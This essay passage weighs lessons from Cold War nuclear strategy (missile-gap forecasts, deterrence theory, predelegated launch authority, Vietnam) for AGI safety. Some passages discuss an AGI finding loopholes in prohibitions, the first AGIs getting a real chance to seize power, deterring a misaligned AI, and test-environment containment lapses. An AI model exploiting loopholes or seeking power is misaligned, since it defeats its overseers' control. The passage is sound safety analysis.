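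*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to Achiam. Its author, a physicist who now works on AI safety, had colleagues who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from its parts and check those predictions with many kinds of test. The solar instrument worked on its first real flight, although nobody could have tested it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

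An AGI that founded and ran a company would have no such specification. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. Much of an AGI's value would come from doing things its developers had not thought of.

Developers could instead specify what the AGI must not do. The essay argues that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed literally, and that if it reliably followed their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience. This is a good objection to relying on a long document, but it doesn't make the document useless. A commenter on the essay notes that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, which helps explain why Achiam's approach seems natural to people working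 on current systems.

Success with those systems may not carry over to AGI. The essay compares this to testing a car at low speed on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in freezing rain. The first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power would be in a situation that no safe test could fully reproduce. The essay still calls the established engineering practices the bare minimum, so it disagrees with Achiam mainly about whether anyone yet knows how to apply them to an AGI's motives. OpenAI itself now concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each gain in capability brings new complexity.

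Achiam's approach works much better for containment than for motives. Another comment on the essay recommends Nancy Leveson's method of specifying the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a piece of equipment, its engineers should treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a condition to prevent. A working internet connection is a similar condition for a model learning to attack computers, and somebody can check for it before the test starts. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

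## How well did the methods work for nuclear weapons?

Nuclear strategy has a good reputation in large part because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The strategists deserve credit for showing how a surprise attack could succeed and how to prevent one. But they relied on forecasts of Soviet missile numbers that were several times too high, and American war plans often ignored their advice. The decades without nuclear war are also weaker evidence for their theories than they seem.

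### What the strategists got right

Wohlstetter's warning about surprise attack held up well. It depended mostly on distances and blast effects, which RAND could calculate, and Israel showed in 1967 that one raid could destroy most of an air force on the ground. The remedy, building forces that could survive such an attack, also worked. The first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and as far as anyone knows, neither superpower ever found a way to destroy all of the other's submarines at once.

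A less obvious idea was that enemies should want each other's weapons to be safe from attack. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who helped found game theory, called it a "fundamental lesson" of that theory that the United States would benefit if Russia had an invulnerable retaliatory force. The political scientist Philip Green quotes him in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), an essay attacking the strategists. Few generals would have thought of Morgenstern's idea, because they had spent their careers trying to make enemy forces vulnerable. The ABM Treaty made the idea policy in 1972.

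The methods also helped to rule out the alternative of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes how the Pentagon had him compare every kind of programme for doing this. His study, finished in 1964, found that the Soviet Union could cancel out such programmes for less than they cost the United States. Systems analysis works best on questions like this one, about costs and physical effects.

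### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had one that worked. Many Americans, including Senator John F. Kennedy, came to believe that a "missile gap" was opening. How many missiles the Soviet Union had mattered a great deal, because a few hundred could have destroyed most American bombers with almost no warning.

*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a secret August 1960 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows how much American agencies disagreed. The table compares their forecasts of Soviet launchers with later estimates. The mid-1961 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later estimates come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and another estimate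 published by the Office of the Historian.

| | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Estimate for October 1963 | – | 105 to 120 |

Even the lowest forecast of Soviet ICBMs for 1961 was at least twice the revised figure. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, later told The Real News Network that the true number was four. A month before the revision, he had heard that the head of the Strategic Air Command believed it was 1,000.

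The 1960 estimate admitted that there was too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet programme, so it relied partly on "more general considerations", such as assumptions about Soviet strategy. It also included a calculation of how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. Even a precise answer to this RAND-style calculation would not have shown whether the Soviets were preparing such an attack. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that much of the evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to overestimates. British intelligence, working from much the same evidence, also came closer to the truth.

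Satellite photographs did more to correct the error than any theory of Soviet behavior. Once analysts had them, their forecast for mid-1963 was about right.

Intelligence agencies made these forecasts, and few people at RAND had clearance to know about the satellites. But RAND had built years of work on the forecasts, and Ellsberg wrote that the new number invalidated "virtually all the classified analyses" he had read. That is too sweeping, since the bomber-basing study had deliberately tried different numbers of Soviet bombs. His claim that his colleagues had misread the danger is better supported. The few Soviet missiles stood on unprotected sites, so in 1961 the Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear a disarming first strike.

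Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviets could not have been pursuing world conquest, because they could have built many more missiles and hadn't. That conclusion is less certain. The September 1961 estimate offered a simpler explanation, that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and the Soviets were waiting for a better one. By the end of the decade, they had more than 1,000 missiles.

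Correcting the number changed American plans little. According to Ellsberg, officials reviewed whether the planned American forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they were excessive. McNamara believed that about 400 missiles would be enough, but he settled on 1,000 because he feared Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer. A government that discovered its rival was not racing to AGI might find it just as hard to slow down once companies, agencies and voters were committed to the race.

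### Politics in technical form

In his book *Deadly Logic* (1966), Green argued that the strategists presented political choices as scientific findings, which made anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence seem ignorant or biased. He also argued that readers stopped noticing the opinions behind an argument once it had numbers in it.

Kahn's work was the easiest for Green to criticize. Green noted that Kahn's figures for a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million dead, with little explanation of where they came from. "With this kind of 'data,'" he wrote, "one can prove anything." Kahn had also admitted that his team did not study how the effects of an attack would interact. He was confident that a country could cope with fallout, destroyed industry or heavy casualties separately, but doubted that it could cope with all three together. A real war would cause all three at once, so this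 admission seriously weakens Kahn's table of recovery times.

Green also attacked Schelling's experiments. In one, two people who couldn't communicate each proposed a way to split $100 between them, and they received the money only if their proposals matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling inferred that hostile governments might also settle on obvious limits without negotiating, such as not using nuclear weapons in a small war. Green replied that the volunteers came from the same culture and had no real quarrel. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch made his volunteers more hostile, he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Still, no government has used nuclear weapons in any of the many wars since, as Schelling's reasoning would lead one to expect.

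Bull (1968), in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, thought some attacks on the strategists were too scurrilous to answer, but accepted that others raised important issues. The best reply to Green is that somebody has to decide how many missiles to buy, and a general who relies on experience is making assumptions too. Green could criticise Kahn's assumptions because Kahn had published them. Green was also unfair in suggesting that the strategists had no serious interest in disarmament, since Schelling had written a 1961 paper on the stability of total disarmament, which Green cites.

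Green's criticism is still a useful check on models of the AGI race, including RAND's, because algebra cannot show that their assumptions are correct.

### The plans behind the theory

Kahn's escalation ladder had 44 rungs, but the first unified American war plan, finished in 1960, had almost no intermediate steps. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers* describes it as a plan to fire everything as quickly as possible. In 1961, Ellsberg drafted a question for Kennedy to ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff about how many people would die if the United States carried out its plan against the Soviet Union and China. According to UMass Amherst's *Nuclear Weapons*, the answer was 600 million, about a fifth of the people then alive. That estimate was probably too low, because the Joint Chiefs did not know about nuclear winter.

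The plans also allowed the United States to strike first if it had warning that the Soviets were preparing to attack. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* notes that a false warning could have started a nuclear war. Wohlstetter had wanted forces that could survive an attack, partly so that nobody would need to act on a warning.

Ellsberg had also discovered that people other than the president could order a nuclear attack. President Eisenhower had authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or if the president was incapacitated, and Kennedy kept the policy. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) later confirmed that top commanders had such instructions.

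Records at the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower worried about senior commanders passing this authority to their subordinates. He had reason to worry, if Ellsberg's recollection is accurate. In *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report, Ellsberg describes a major in South Korea who had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could send them to attack Russia and China.

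Delegating the authority to order a nuclear attack had a sensible purpose, which was to stop an enemy from preventing retaliation by destroying Washington. But the policy was secret, so it did little to deter the Soviets, and each additional person who could order an attack increased the risk of an unauthorised one. The theory usually treated each country as a single player making a single decision, which hid this risk.

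Governments also kept competing after both sides could destroy each other. A War on the Rocks review of Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* asks why leaders took so little comfort in mutual assured destruction if the theory was so powerful. The leaders may have been foolish, or they may not have believed the stalemate would last. Two governments with secure weapons might keep racing to AGI for the second reason.

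### Vietnam

McNamara's Pentagon applied similar reasoning to Vietnam, with much worse results. In Operation Rolling Thunder, from 1965 to 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in increasing steps, hoping that its leaders would give in to avoid heavier bombing, but they did not. In the south, American commanders measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to exaggerate their counts and gave little idea of who was winning.

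Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, later argued that the Vietnam War had suffered from too little analysis. His staff had found that the enemy started most of the fighting and so could keep its losses to a level it could replace, which meant killing more soldiers would not win the war. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also shows that good analysis may not change a policy leaders are committed to. The bombing failed for a different reason. The Americans knew how many bombs they had dropped but badly misjudged how much North Vietnam would endure. Anyone trying to deter a misaligned AI would know even less about what it could tolerate.

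### Eighty years without a nuclear war

If the risk of nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − *r*)^80. At an annual risk of 1 percent, that chance is about 45 percent, so a world that dangerous could plausibly have avoided nuclear war. At 2 percent, it is about 20 percent.

The absence of nuclear war is still some evidence about the risk. Lundgren (2018) explains in *What Are the Odds* how to use Bayes's theorem to draw conclusions from very little evidence. Someone who takes one black ball from an urn should think it more likely that most of the balls are black, but can't be sure. Suppose that in 1945 an observer had considered four levels of annual risk equally likely. The last column shows how likely the observer should consider each level after 80 years without nuclear war.

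| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years of peace | Probability that this is the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 58 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 28 percent |
| 2 percent | 20 percent | 13 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

The observer can nearly rule out a 5 percent risk, but not a 1 or 2 percent risk. With these probabilities, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years would still be about 31 percent.

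Modern estimates fall within this range. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent a year. In a survey described by Harvard Kennedy School, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.26 percent a year.

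A low risk of nuclear war would not prove that deterrence had worked. The Soviet leaders may never have wanted to attack, or may have held back for reasons that had little to do with protected missiles. Defenders of deterrence can reasonably point to Khrushchev's retreat over Cuba, when he clearly feared nuclear war. But the near misses during the same crisis suggest that luck mattered too, and we can't test how the Cold War would have gone without the strategists.

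### Less time, but more tests

Strategists had time to recover from their mistakes about nuclear weapons. The missile submarines arrived 15 years after Hiroshima, and the ABM Treaty 27 years after. Alarm over the missile gap lasted about four years before satellites showed that it was false. If Brundage is right that AI could change the strategic balance within weeks or months, governments might have to act long before anyone discovered a similar mistake.

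Rehman argues in his Modern War Institute essay that nuclear deterrence theory is still the richest body of thought on problems such as escalation and mutual vulnerability, so strategists should keep using it, but selectively. He says the theory matured slowly, at a time when governments tightly controlled the weapons and could physically measure them. AGI would offer neither advantage, since private companies are building it and much of what matters is software. But Rehman overstates how well governments controlled and measured nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, when some commanders could launch them without the president and American intelligence counted missiles that did not exist. Strategists struggled even with a technology that was easier to observe and control than AGI would be.

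Rehman gives the example of 1949, when American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test. Some senior American officials still didn't want to believe that the Soviets had the bomb. The first AGI won't leave such particles to collect, and experts may disagree for months about whether a system qualifies. Belief in an imaginary AGI gap could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did, and a real gap could go unnoticed.

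Rehman also warns against assuming that AI's effects will be as sudden as the bomb's, since electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy. If AGI spreads as slowly, governments may have more time to think than Brundage fears.

AI developers can also put a model through a dangerous scenario thousands of times, which nuclear strategists could not do with a nuclear crisis. Eighty years without nuclear war rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual risks above about 3.7 percent. If a model got through 100,000 independent test runs without a failure, its developers could rule out a failure rate above about 0.003 percent per run at the same confidence level.

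But that figure applies only to situations like the test, and no safe test can give a superintelligence a real chance of gaining power. Developers can measure how well their safeguards work as each generation of models becomes more capable, but they would still have to extrapolate to systems nobody has tested, and the Air Force's forecast of 700 Soviet launchers was also an extrapolation.
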